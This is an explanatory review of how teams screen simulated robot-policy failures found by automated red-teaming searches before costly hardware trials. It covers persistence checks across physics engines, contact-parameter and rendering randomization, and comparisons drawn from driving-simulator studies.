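# Screening simulated robot failures across simulators and randomized physics before hardware trials

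## What a simulated failure is and why it is screened before a robot trial

A simulated failure is an episode in which a robot's control program, running in a computer model of the robot and its surroundings, does not complete its task or does something unsafe. Developers look for these failures in simulation because simulated trials cost little and break nothing. Some of the failures would also occur on the real robot, while others come from errors in the model. Screening means testing each failure further in simulation, under changed conditions, before a trial on the real robot.

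### The parts of a simulated trial

The control program is typically a learned policy, a neural network that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. Many current policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. One such model, π0.5, appears often in this literature. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (Abbas and Seraj, 2026) uses a version that receives two small camera images and the state of the joints and gripper, and returns the next 15 steps of commands.

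The simulator supplies the camera images and computes the results of the robot's actions. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two layers. The physics engine, commonly MuJoCo, PhysX or Bullet, computes how bodies move and what forces act when they touch. The simulation platform built around it provides scenes, robot models, simulated sensors and a renderer, which draws what the robot's cameras would see. The engine advances a few milliseconds at a time, so a single policy action can span tens of physics steps. Its contact parameters set the friction, stiffness and damping between touching bodies, the distance at which contact begins, and the speed at which the engine pushes overlapping bodies apart. A short script, called the success check, labels each episode a success or a failure.

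The policy is also a source of randomness. Diffusion and flow-matching policies, two common designs, start from random noise and refine it into commands. The policy seed is the random number that determines which noise the policy draws. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) replaced the random draw with one constant noise vector without changing the network. On an obstacle course, the robot took different routes depending on the vector, and a well-chosen vector raised the success rate by up to 79 percentage points on simulated tasks. The same policy can therefore succeed or fail in the same scene depending on the noise it draws.

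### How search produces candidate failures

Ordinary test scenes reveal failures slowly, so researchers have automated the search. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scene by 25 numbers, including object positions, camera pose, light position and reflection color. An optimizer proposes eight scenes at a time. If a proposed scene makes the instruction false, for example by placing a bowl far from the plate it should be "next to", a repair step moves the objects back. The policy then runs four times in each scene, and the optimizer shifts its next proposals toward scenes that raise the failure rate or produce unfamiliar activity inside the network.

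Other searches change the objects in the scene. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) deforms the object until the policy can no longer handle it. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a hazardous or fragile object where the arm is likely to meet it, and rejects placements in which objects intersect or the scene collapses. Each search returns candidate failures, which are scenarios in which the policy fails in simulation and which nobody has yet tried on a robot.

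Some of these candidates were selected by chance. A scene with a true failure rate of 30% will fail in exactly three of four runs about 8% of the time, so a search through thousands of scenes collects many that look far worse than they are. The score also does not distinguish a weak policy from a faulty simulation. If a quirk of the engine makes episodes fail, the optimizer will move toward scenes that trigger it.

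### Where artifacts come from

An artifact is a simulated failure that the simulator or its scoring code causes and that would not occur on the robot. The clearest cases involve contact. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode in which a policy placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one physics step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 meters per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The physics engine had wrongly computed an overlap between the can and the basket wall and pushed them apart. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

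Rendered scenes also differ from real ones in lighting, texture, camera calibration and image noise, some of which Zhao and colleagues' search varies deliberately. A policy that fails to locate a bowl under rendered glare may locate it without difficulty on a real table.

Timing can matter just as much. Wong and colleagues cite an assembly experiment by Kataoka and colleagues in which a policy succeeded in 50% of real attempts when the simulation modeled the timing of the robot's actuation, with noise and interpolation, and never succeeded when it did not. The experiment concerns transfer to hardware rather than false failures, but it shows that a delay missing from the simulator can determine whether a policy succeeds.

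The scoring code can also affect whether an episode counts as a failure. Zhou and colleagues found that success checks in RoboTwin, a widely used benchmark, use the gripper opening that the robot was commanded to reach, which is not part of the simulated physics.

### What a robot trial costs

Hardware trials require a lot of human attention. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) points out that even when a protocol fixes the starting scene, a person sets it up before every run, and that rigorous protocols still rely on human raters to judge the result. On the low-cost arm farm of *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), resetting the scene is the main manual step. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with a standardized reset procedure, took 202 minutes for 180 physical trials, or about 67 seconds each. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), a paper from the company behind the testing tool it describes, reports 30,000 simulated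 trials in under 14 hours on one workstation, which is roughly forty times RoboDojo's rate and involves no manual resets.

Candidate failures are also harder to set up than a benchmark's fixed tasks, since each has its own scene. Goel and colleagues had to 3D-print every deformed object and ran 40 trials for each shape in their insertion task. Success fell from 90% on the normal plug to 22.5% and 55% on the two deformed ones, so the simulated failures also occurred on the real robot. Careless resets also spoil the test. In *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), a policy for placing a cube succeeded when run once on its own but failed all five times in a continuous loop, because each episode began where the last had ended.

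Each attempt also wears the machine and carries some risk. The hazards in Zhang and colleagues' search include damage to the robot, damage to other property and misuse of dangerous items, so testing such a candidate on hardware could cause the accident the team wants to prevent. An operator also has to be available. Even *ScaleEvals* (2026), which eliminates resets between episodes and uses acrylic barriers to keep objects in place, automatically messages an operator when an arm develops a hardware problem. These demands keep trial budgets small. Researchers typically compare manipulation policies on only 20 to 30 real trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). *XPolicyLab* (2026) concludes more generally that the resources needed for physical trials, not for more simulated runs, now limit progress.

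### The screen, step by step

A screen is a set of further simulated tests that a candidate failure must pass before a hardware trial. To pass, the failure must persist, meaning it occurs again after a change that should not matter if the failure is real. The tests that need the least compute run first.

1. Discover the candidate by search, and save the scene, the seeds and the commands that the policy issued.
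2. Rerun the scene with nothing changed, several times.
3. Vary the policy seed, to learn whether the failure depends on one unlucky draw.
4. Vary the contact parameters within the range that the real objects could plausibly have.
5. Vary the rendering: light, texture, camera position, image noise.
6. Rebuild the scene in a different physics engine and run the policy there, along with a control scene, meaning an ordinary scene in which the policy should succeed.
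7. Try the survivors on the robot.

The unchanged rerun is worth doing because a computer given the same inputs often returns a different result. Abbas and Seraj reran unchanged policies from identical simulator seeds and found that about a third of the paired outcomes changed. When the task was to put a box of butter on a box of raisins, the same policy succeeded in 14 of 16 episodes and then in 8 of the same 16. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists possible causes of such differences for a wheeled robot in the Gazebo simulator, including floating-point arithmetic, the order in which the software handles events, fluctuations in the controller's running time and delays in messages between components.

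Other set-ups are almost perfectly repeatable. In *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), 293 runs replayed an episode without changing anything; 283 matched the original bit for bit, and 290 kept every outcome. The ten inexact replays diverged after an extra collision-detection pass and matched exactly once the researchers left it out. A team therefore has to measure the repeatability of its own simulator before it can interpret any later test. If a third of outcomes change between identical runs, a failure that disappears under new friction settings may have disappeared under the old ones too.

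A failure can be repeatable and still be an artifact of the simulator. Zhou and colleagues, for example, can reproduce the flying can exactly by replaying the recorded commands in the engine from the first step. Rerunning the simulation unchanged only removes failures that occurred by chance, so later steps are needed to remove artifacts.

### What counts as the same failure

A candidate persists in another simulator only if the policy has the same type of failure there, at the same stage of the task. Kim's classification has four types of failure: the gripper closes without touching the object, the object drops during transport, the robot hits something it should not, or time runs out. The stage is how far the policy had got in the task: approach, grasp, carry, placement, or after the release.

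In one task from Abbas and Seraj's survey, the robot must move a mustard bottle into a bin. In 13 of 16 episodes, the policy gripped the bottle and then dropped it. This failure persists in a second simulator if the bottle also slips during the carry there. If the gripper instead closes beside the bottle, the original failure has not persisted, even though both simulators record an unsuccessful episode.

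The looser rule, which counts any failure in the second simulator, cannot separate real failures from artifacts when a policy fails at everything there. Kim tested one trained model that succeeded in 97.65% of episodes on LIBERO, a benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, and in none of 68 scenarios in Isaac Sim. Kim attributes the drop to the change of simulator, but the 68 scenarios are Kim's own industrial suite and not LIBERO's tasks, so the engine may not be the only difference. Under the looser rule, every candidate carried over to those scenarios would have counted as persistent, including artifacts. Control scenes reveal this problem, because if the policy fails in those too, its failure on the candidate carries no information. Zhang and colleagues use a related check. They separate runs in which the robot never touches any task-relevant object, which they label collapse, from runs in which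 it attempts the task and does harm.

A policy can behave differently from run to run, so persistence is measured as a rate, and a team has to set a threshold beforehand, such as the same failure in at least six of ten runs. The failure labels also need checking. Abbas and Seraj warn that RoboLab, the benchmark they used, over-counts cases of a robot going for the wrong object. Two simulators that shared such a label would seem to agree more often than they do.

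### Four outcomes and a worked example

A screen is correct when it passes a real failure, which a robot trial then confirms, or rejects an artifact, which saves a trial. It can also make two kinds of error. Passing an artifact wastes a robot trial, and rejecting a real failure is a false discard.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a search returns 100 candidate failures, of which 30 are real (a base rate of 30%). Suppose also that the screen passes 90% of the real failures and 30% of the artifacts, and that a robot trial is always correct.

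| | Screen passes it | Screen rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Real failure (30) | 27 | 3 |
| Artifact (70) | 21 | 49 |

The team now takes 48 candidates to the robot instead of 100, and 27 of them fail there in the same way as in simulation. This share, called the physical reproduction rate, rises from 30% to 56%. Screening also removes three real failures that the team would have seen on the robot.

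If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of real failures that the screen passes and *f* the share of artifacts that it passes, the reproduction rate after screening is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). Screening multiplies the odds that a candidate is a real failure by *s*/*f*, which is 3 here, so odds of 30 to 70 become 90 to 70. Ten trials per candidate at RoboDojo's pace take about 11 minutes, so rejecting 52 candidates would save nearly ten hours of robot time, plus the work of building 52 scenes.

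### Three views of how to choose

Requiring a failure to persist assumes that an artifact depends on the details of one simulator and should disappear when those details change. Research on automated driving gives this idea some support. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that, in most cases, other simulators do not reproduce the failures found in one. Many of those failures may be artifacts, but the simulators may also be too different from each other for agreement to mean much.

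Zhou and colleagues instead inspect the physics of the episode itself, so they don't have to rebuild the scene in a second engine. Their tool records every physics step and flags objects that move faster than gravity or contact with the robot could move them. The researchers then trace the motion to its cause.

The remaining view is that a team should spend some of its robot trials on varied candidates and learn from the results which kinds of simulated failure to trust. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* applies a similar idea to policy evaluation, combining many simulated trials with a few real ones.

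These views differ on three questions. The first is whether simulators share mistakes, because an artifact that two engines share passes a test of agreement between them. The second is how much screening raises the physical reproduction rate in practice, where the example's 90% and 30% are unknown. The third is which real failures the screen rejects. This is the hardest to observe, because rejected candidates are not tested on the robot unless the team deliberately includes some.

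## The case for requiring failure in several physics engines

A second physics engine helps distinguish failures caused by the policy from failures caused by the simulator. A policy that misjudges the position of a bowl or closes the gripper too early should make the same mistake in any engine. But if an episode fails because one engine miscalculates an overlap, an engine that other people wrote with other methods will probably not repeat the error. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco apply this reasoning to driving software. They call a failure simulator-agnostic if the software also fails on the same scenario in a different simulator with equivalent capabilities, and they assume that a failure in all three of their simulators is a true defect.

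The test requires no knowledge of a simulator's internals. Sorokin and colleagues treat each simulator as a black box and compare only the results, pointing out that developers usually cannot debug a simulator, let alone repair it. A team can therefore use closed commercial software and does not need to know in advance what kind of artifact to look for.

### Origins in evolved robot controllers

The idea of requiring failure in several engines came from work on the opposite problem, robot controllers that succeeded in simulation but failed on the robot. In evolutionary robotics, an optimizer tries thousands of controllers in simulation and breeds new ones from the best, so it tends to find controllers that exploit an engine's errors. Boeing (2009) proposed scoring every controller in several engines in *Design of a Physics Abstraction Layer*.

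Boeing's example is a walking robot whose controller relies on the moment when a foot strikes the ground. In a single engine, the foot always lands at the same instant, and the controller can come to depend on that timing. Another engine may include air resistance or detect collisions more precisely, so the foot lands slightly earlier or later, and only a controller that tolerates the difference scores well in both. The argument assumes, as Boeing states, that each simulator gets more of its behavior right than wrong. *Measuring Transferability in Simulated Robotics*, a short proposal by Celis (2012), expresses the same intuition, that all simulators are unrealistic in different ways, so the behaviors on which they agree are more likely to transfer.

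Boeing tested the method on a physical underwater vehicle that had to follow a swimming pool wall at a distance of one meter. He tried three controllers, each evolved in a single simulation: one in the Newton Game Dynamics engine, one in PhysX with the water modeled as particles, and one in PhysX without the particle model. All three lost the wall. A controller evolved with both kinds of water model kept its distance in five runs, apart from a gap in the sonar readings during one of them. Boeing concluded that combining different methods of modeling water mattered more than combining different implementations of one method. The comparison is small, with two runs for each single-simulator controller. His walking robots gave a less clear result because some controllers evolved in a single simulator also worked on them.

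*Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap* (Boeing and Braunl, 2012) presented the approach as a way to produce robust controllers without using a robot until the end. *Bridging the Reality Gap* (Eaton, 2016) used simulators in sequence, which is closer to screening. Eaton evolved kicking motions for the Nao, a small humanoid robot, in the V-REP simulator, tested the successful ones in a second simulator, Webots, and used the robot only for those that also worked in Webots. This was meant to save robot time and avoid damage, and Eaton reports that the kick transferred "with reasonable fidelity".

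Agreement on failure, which a screen requires, is weaker evidence than the agreement on success that these projects required. A kick that sends the ball forward in two engines has met a narrow requirement twice, but a robot can fail in the second engine for many reasons unrelated to the first failure, including a mistake in rebuilding the scene. A screen therefore depends more heavily than Boeing's or Eaton's work did on control scenes and on a strict definition of what counts as the same failure.

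### How the engines compute contact

A second engine adds information only if it computes the relevant physics differently. For manipulation, the most important differences are in how engines handle contact. Real solid objects barely penetrate each other, but in a simulator that advances a few milliseconds at a time, two objects often overlap after a step, and the simulator has to calculate the force that pushes them apart.

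Boeing describes one long-standing solution, the penalty method. When two bodies overlap, the engine inserts a spring between them and removes it as they separate. The spring must be stiff to keep the bodies from sinking far into each other, but a stiff spring needs very short time steps to remain stable.

PhysX normally treats contact as a hard constraint, so bodies may not overlap. Its solver looks for impulses that satisfy this constraint at every contact by correcting the contacts repeatedly for a fixed number of passes. The passes often end before the solution is exact, leaving some overlap. The engine then removes the overlap by driving the bodies apart at up to a set speed, which can eject an object such as the can in Zhou and colleagues' study. Bullet's default solver also applies impulses contact by contact. Its users can set what fraction of the overlap each step corrects, and can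 soften the constraint.

MuJoCo uses soft constraints, which let bodies overlap slightly, and the contact force rises smoothly as they press together. The engine finds all the forces at once by solving a convex optimization problem, which has a single solution. But its friction model allows a little slip under any sideways load, so an object in a closed gripper can slowly creep.

Drake offers two contact models. In its compliant point model, force grows with the depth of overlap at a point. In its pressure-field model, each object has an imaginary internal pressure that rises from zero at the surface to a maximum deep inside. When two objects overlap, Drake finds the surface on which their pressures are equal and adds up the pressure over that patch. A patch can resist twisting as well as pushing, so a flat fingertip can keep a box from pivoting. An engine that uses a single contact point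 needs a separate friction term to resist twisting.

These differences help a team choose the second engine. If a mug slides slowly out of the gripper in MuJoCo, rerunning the trial in PhysX is useful because a hard-contact solver does not creep in the same way. If an object jumps after release in PhysX, MuJoCo is a good check because its contact forces build up gradually. Two engines that both solve hard contacts with repeated impulses provide a weaker check on each other.

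Older comparisons suggest that no engine can serve as the reference for the others. Boeing tested thirteen engines on friction, bouncing, collision detection, joint stability and stacking, and none performed adequately in every test. Erez, Tassa and Todorov (2015), who developed MuJoCo, compared it with Bullet, PhysX and two other engines and found that each did best on the kind of system it was designed for. Le Lidec and colleagues (2023) examined the physical approximations in the main contact models and found that some common ones can considerably widen the gap between simulation and reality.

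### Moving one scene to another engine

Suppose a policy fails to place a can in a basket in MuJoCo, and the team wants to repeat the scene in PhysX. The team starts with the collision shapes. MuJoCo replaces a mesh with its convex hull, the tightest surrounding shape without dents. The hull of a basket has no opening, so someone has to build the basket from several convex pieces. PhysX can use convex pieces too, but it also offers a representation that follows the true surface. If the two baskets differ by a few millimeters at the rim, the can may catch on one and not the other. Using the same pieces in both engines avoids this mismatch.

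An engine can derive mass and inertia from an object's shape and density, but the result depends on which mesh it uses and on whether it counts overlapping pieces twice. So the team should read the mass, center of mass and inertia from the first engine and enter them explicitly in the second.

Friction is easy to get wrong because engines have different default rules for combining the coefficients of two touching materials. For a fingertip with a coefficient of 1.0 and a can with 0.5, MuJoCo uses the larger value, 1.0, PhysX uses the average, 0.75, and Bullet uses the product, 0.5. A team that copies both coefficients from MuJoCo to Bullet can halve the friction without noticing. It has to match the combined value instead, and can check the match by comparing the slope angle at which a block starts to slide in each engine.

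Each command also has to last the same amount of simulated time in every engine. If the policy sends 20 commands a second, each command lasts 50 milliseconds, which is 25 steps of 2 milliseconds in one engine or 10 steps of 5 milliseconds in another. The camera has to record its image at the same point in that interval in every engine.

The last physical settings are the controller gains, which determine how strongly each joint pulls toward its commanded position and how much it resists motion. MuJoCo expresses the stiffness of a rotating joint per radian, while the scene files that NVIDIA's Isaac Sim reads express it per degree. A stiffness of 100 newton-meters per radian equals about 1.75 per degree, so copying 100 into an Isaac Sim scene file would make the joint about 57 times too stiff. Commanding the same joint movement in both engines and comparing the resulting curves reveals such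 mistakes.

Engines tuned to match each other may still not match the robot. *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* (2020) tuned two popular rigid-body simulators to reproduce motion-captured tasks performed by a real robot, and the tuned settings performed better than generic ones. *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* used tracking markers on a real arm and a cube to compare several simulators with the same physical task. Without this kind of calibration, a disagreement between two engines may only reflect their default settings.

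The policy then has to run in the new engine and respond to what it observes there. If its recorded commands were simply replayed, a small difference at the first touch would leave the gripper in the wrong place for every later step. As a control, Sorokin and colleagues ran all their driving networks on 16 ordinary roads, ten times each in every simulator, and saw no failures.

They reached that point by training the networks for all the simulators. One of the three networks, TCP, failed consistently in its published form until they retrained it on driving data from all three simulators. A robot team screening a finished policy cannot retrain it, because that would produce a different policy from the one it wants to test. The driving experiments therefore show how well cross-simulator testing works when the software has been trained for each simulator. A manipulation policy may do much worse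 in a simulator it was not trained for, as Kim's model did in Isaac Sim.

Software can reduce the work of testing in several engines. Boeing's Physics Abstraction Layer took one description of a robot and its surroundings and passed it to many engines. Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's framework for robot learning, began with PhysX and has added support for Newton, an open-source engine unrelated to the one in Boeing's pool experiment. One of Newton's solvers is a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors. Switching from PhysX to that solver changes the contact method, but switching from MuJoCo to it changes much less. Compatibility can still be a problem. Sorokin and colleagues needed a second computer because one of their simulators, BeamNG, runs only on Windows and another would not run on their Windows machine.

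Even a careful port to another physics engine changes only part of the simulation. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) groups the differences between simulation and reality under dynamics, perception and sensing, actuation and control, and system design. A new engine changes the dynamics, but the camera model, motor model and object meshes usually carry over, along with any errors in them. This is one reason simulators may share mistakes.

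### Rules for combining the results

Once a candidate has run in several engines, the team needs a rule for combining the results. The strictest rule keeps a candidate only if the failure occurs in every engine. A looser one requires failure in at least *m* of *k* engines. The table continues the invented example of 100 candidates, 30 of them real, with each additional engine assumed to reproduce 90% of real failures and 30% of artifacts, independently of the others.

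| Rule for the further engines | Real failures passed | Artifacts passed | Reproduction rate on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engine, must fail | 27.0 | 21.0 | 56% |
| Two engines, at least one fails | 29.7 | 35.7 | 45% |
| Two engines, both fail | 24.3 | 6.3 | 79% |
| Three engines, at least two fail | 29.2 | 15.1 | 66% |
| Three engines, all fail | 21.9 | 1.9 | 92% |

The strict rules produce the highest reproduction rates but also discard the most real failures. Requiring two out of three is a reasonable compromise for a team that can port its simulation to the extra engine, since it loses fewer than one real failure in 30 and still removes most of the artifacts. All these figures depend on the engines making errors independently, and engines that share artifacts would remove fewer of them.

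The number of reruns within each engine also matters. A failure that occurs in 90% of runs has only a 59% chance of occurring in all five of five runs. Requiring failure in all five would suit a nearly deterministic driving network better than a manipulation policy that draws new random noise each time.

Another approach multiplies a scene's failure rates in two simulators. A scene that fails in 90% of runs in one and 40% in the other scores 0.36, and a scene that never fails in one of them scores zero. Researchers can then rank scenes by score for a limited number of robot trials without having to label each one pass or fail.

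The optimizer can also run every proposed scene in two simulators during the search and favor scenes that fail in both. This joint search avoids spending hours on failures that a later test would reject, but both simulators must work for every scene the optimizer might propose. Screening after the search requires porting only the candidate failures.

### Digital siblings

Driving researchers have measured multiplication and joint search on a larger scale than anyone in the robot work above. Borg and colleagues gave them reason to distrust single simulators when they ran the same pedestrian detector in two commercial driving simulators and found inconsistent safety violations. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues responded in *Two is Better Than One* (2023) with "digital siblings", two general-purpose simulators that together stand in for a more faithful one.

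The two sibling simulators are BeamNG, which models a car as masses joined by springs, and Udacity, which uses PhysX and rigid bodies. The reference is a digital twin of a real 1:16-scale electric car. The software under test keeps the car in its lane. A search generated 10,260 road tests across the two siblings, and the researchers also ran each sibling's roads in the other. They grouped the roads by number of turns and sharpest curvature, calculated the share of failures in each group for each sibling, and multiplied the two shares. They then ran the same roads in the twin.

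One group of roads had three turns and a maximum curvature of 0.25. The car failed on some of them in Udacity but on none in BeamNG, so the product of the two failure rates was zero, and the car completed all of them in the twin. On the roads with a single turn and a curvature of 0.23, the car failed every time in both Udacity and BeamNG and half the time in the twin.

The researchers tested three networks, each in one version trained on simulator images and one trained on images that another network had altered to look like photographs. For each of these six cases, the table gives the correlation between failure rates in the siblings and in the twin, then the area under the precision-recall curve for predicting which groups contain any failure in the twin. The maximum area is 1, and random guessing would score roughly 0.1 to 0.2 because failing groups are rare.

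| Network and images | Correlation: BeamNG | Correlation: Udacity | Correlation: product | Prediction: BeamNG | Prediction: Udacity | Prediction: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, simulated | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.710 | 0.654 | 0.512 | 0.684 |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.700 | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.742 |
| Epoch, simulated | 0.561 | 0.428 | 0.571 | 0.599 | 0.604 | 0.622 |
| Dave-2, photo-like | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.457 | 0.403 | 0.306 | 0.398 |
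| Chauffeur, photo-like | 0.417 | 0.337 | 0.422 | 0.481 | 0.300 | 0.496 |
| Epoch, photo-like | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.450 | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.641 |

The product did best in four of the six cases on each measure. BeamNG by itself did better on both measures for Chauffeur with simulated images, and it predicted failures slightly better for Dave-2 with photo-like images. For Epoch with photo-like images, the product predicted the twin's failures best but correlated with the twin less well than either sibling did.

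The gains over the better simulator are small. Averaged over the six cases, the product beat BeamNG alone by about 0.015 in both correlation and prediction. Its correlation was about 0.08 higher than Udacity's. Biagiola and colleagues describe the siblings as protection against relying on the less reliable simulator. This is useful because a team without a twin cannot know which of its simulators is better. When the researchers compared how far the car strayed from the center of its lane instead of how often it failed, BeamNG alone correlated better with the twin in all six cases.

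Grouping the roads also makes the method less strict than screening each road individually. Suppose a group contains two roads, and the car fails on one in BeamNG and on the other in Udacity. Each simulator then has a failure rate of 0.5, and the product of the rates is 0.25, although neither road fails in both simulators. The study supports the claim that agreement between simulators identifies dangerous kinds of road, which is weaker than claiming that it confirms individual failures.

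### Searching in two simulators at once

Sorokin and colleagues built a tool called MultiSim that applies the joint search to the same task. For each proposed road *x*, it calculates a list of scores:

F(*x*) = (f₁(*x*), …, f_j(*x*), f_d(*x*), f_a(*x*))

The first *j* scores measure how far the car strays from the center of its lane in each simulator. The disagreement term f_d is the average difference between those scores, and f_a measures how much the road differs from roads the search has already tried. The optimizer favors new roads on which the car strays far in every simulator and by similar amounts.

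The experiments used BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, the simulator that served as the digital twin in the siblings study. MultiSim searched in two of them for up to six hours. The researchers then took up to three failures from each group of similar roads and ran each one five times in the third simulator. They counted a failure as valid only if the car failed all five times.

On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, against 65% for the siblings method and 47% for a search in one simulator. The rate varied widely between simulator pairs, and the best pair for two of the networks was the worst for the third. With BeamNG and Donkey, it was 99% for the network DAVE-2 and 98% for ViT, but about 25% for TCP. With BeamNG and Udacity, it was 80% for TCP and 55% for DAVE-2. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that BeamNG and Donkey are better at exposing control faults because their vehicle dynamics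 differ, while BeamNG and Udacity are better at exposing perception faults because their images differ more. They proposed this after seeing the results and did not test it separately.

Some of the disagreements look like artifacts. In BeamNG, but not in the other simulators, the car often moved into the left lane just before the end of the road, possibly because of how BeamNG draws the road's end. Other disagreements may come from borderline roads. A classifier trained to predict disagreement predicted it between the regions where the car passed and the regions where it failed. Using the classifier to skip such roads raised TCP's lowest rate from about 25% to 44% but lowered DAVE-2's rate from 98.5% to 92.9%.

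Searching for failures took about 1,395 hours of computing, while checking them by rerunning more than 6,000 failing tests took a little over 25 hours. Once a team has working ports, computing time is therefore a minor part of the effort a cross-engine screen requires.

### What the 70% measures

The study counts a failure as valid if the car failed in all three simulators, and part of MultiSim's advantage follows from that definition. MultiSim's failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur in only one more, while failures from a single-simulator search had to recur in two. Suppose that two thirds of single-simulator failures recur in a second simulator and 70% of those recur in the third. Then 47% of the single-simulator failures would be valid, and discarding those that did not recur in the second simulator would raise the rate to 70%. The study reports these same rates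 for single-simulator search and MultiSim, so the gap between them does not show that joint search finds better failures.

The siblings method is a fairer comparison because its failures were also checked in only one further simulator. MultiSim outperforms it by an average of five percentage points. For DAVE-2, a search in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures (those that persisted in every simulator) as the best MultiSim pair did, along with many more that did not persist. For TCP, two of the MultiSim pairs found significantly more valid failures than searches in Udacity or Donkey alone. A team that searches in one simulator and screens afterward may therefore miss few valid failures in some cases and many in others.

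The 99% figure has a further weakness. When MultiSim searched in BeamNG and Donkey, it used Udacity for the final check, and Sorokin and colleagues observed that the car steers less effectively in Udacity than in the other two simulators. They suggest that this may explain why Udacity seemed reliable as a check but produced many failures when used for searches. A car that steers poorly will fail on most difficult roads, so checking with it will confirm nearly any failure, real or not. Easy control roads do not reveal the problem, because the car completes them. A better control would be a set of difficult roads that the car had completed in both of the other simulators.

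Neither driving study put a physical car on the test roads. Biagiola and colleagues rely on earlier work showing that, for three lane-keeping networks, the distribution of steering angles in the twin was statistically indistinguishable from that of the real small car, but similar steering overall does not establish that the real car would leave the lane on the same roads. MultiSim comes closest to a hardware test when it searches in BeamNG and Udacity and then checks the shared failures in Donkey, the simulator built to copy that car. In that check, 55% of the failures persisted for DAVE-2 and 80% for TCP.

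## The case for varying contact parameters, rendering and policy seeds

A team without a second working simulator can vary the one it has. A script can change friction, mass, motor stiffness, lighting or the policy seed in seconds, and the policy stays in a simulator where it handles ordinary scenes. The argument for doing this is that measurement can narrow the friction of the robot's fingertips or the delay in its motors only to a range. Some combination of values within those ranges matches the real robot, but nobody knows which. A failure that occurs in 90% of the combinations will probably occur on the real robot too, while one that occurs in 5% is probably peculiar to a few settings.

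### From noise envelopes to adversarial objects

Like the use of several engines, this idea began as a way to produce controllers that work on a real robot. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, divided a simulation into features that correspond to something real, such as how a sensor responds to a wall, and features that exist only because the program needs some value there. He varied the first kind modestly from trial to trial, so that controllers had to tolerate errors in them, and the second kind so widely that controllers relying on them would score badly. In one experiment, a small wheeled robot had to remember which side of a corridor a lamp was on and turn that way at the junction. Controllers evolved in a very crude simulation also did this on the real robot.

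Researchers who train neural networks later adopted a similar method called domain randomization. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017), Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector on rendered images with random textures, lights and camera positions. They reasoned that, with enough variety in training, a real photograph would be just one more variation for the network. Others have since randomized the physics when training walking robots and dexterous hands.

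Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to failures and finished with a physical test, so their *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* is the closest precedent for a screen. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier err. Many earlier examples stopped working when the camera moved. Athalye and colleagues searched for a surface pattern *x* that maximizes

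E[log P(*y* | *t*(*x*))]

where *y* is the wrong label, *t* is a random view of the object, and E is the average over views. The views differed in angle, distance, lighting and background, and a penalty kept the pattern close to the original. The researchers then 3D-printed a turtle and photographed it 100 times. The classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in two. It labeled a printed baseball an espresso in 59 of 100.

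Those failures carried over from rendered images to real ones, which supports the argument about ranges. However, the test involved no contact or moving robot. The failures were also optimized to persist, whereas a screen has to check whether failures already found by a search persist.

### Setting the ranges

The ranges should come from measurement where possible. The team can weigh each object to find its mass. For friction, the team can tilt a surface covered in fingertip material until the object slides, then repeat the test with worn fingertips and dusty objects to see how much the result varies. The robot's logs show the delay between a command and the joint's first movement.

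Joint stiffness and damping are harder because the team has to fit them. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) did this for SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real test scenes. They replayed commands recorded on a real robot and searched for the stiffness and damping that made the simulated gripper follow the real path most closely. When they copied the real controller's values instead, the simulated gripper missed the can it was supposed to grasp.

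The accuracy of this fit affected how well SIMPLER ranked policies. For each policy, Li and colleagues found the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy the simulator put in the wrong order relative to it, then averaged these differences. A perfect ranking scores zero. On a can-picking task, the simulator scored 0.031 with the fitted values, and 0.070 and 0.100 with two less accurate settings.

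Some contact parameters have no real-world value to measure, such as PhysX's speed limit for separating overlapping bodies. Jakobi's distinction suggests varying such settings widely, because a failure that occurs at only one value depends on the simulator. But extreme values can break the task. When Zhou and colleagues capped the separation speed at 1 meter per second for whole episodes, one policy's success rate at placing objects in a basket fell from 90% to 50%. The screening team therefore needs control scenes for these settings too.

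### Sampling around a candidate

The team keeps the candidate's scene fixed and draws a new value for every parameter before each run. It varies the parameters together because they interact. For example, a heavy bottle may slip only if the fingertips are also slick. If the policy fails in *k* of *n* runs, *k*/*n* estimates how often it fails across plausible parameter values, and a confidence interval gives the uncertainty in that estimate.

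In an invented example, a gripper lifts a 0.6-kilogram bottle, accelerating it upward at 2 meters per second squared. Holding the bottle takes about 7.1 newtons of friction. Two fingers that each press with 10 newtons can supply 20 newtons times the friction coefficient, so the bottle slips whenever the coefficient is below about 0.354. The search found the failure at a coefficient of 0.30. The team requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed 50%.

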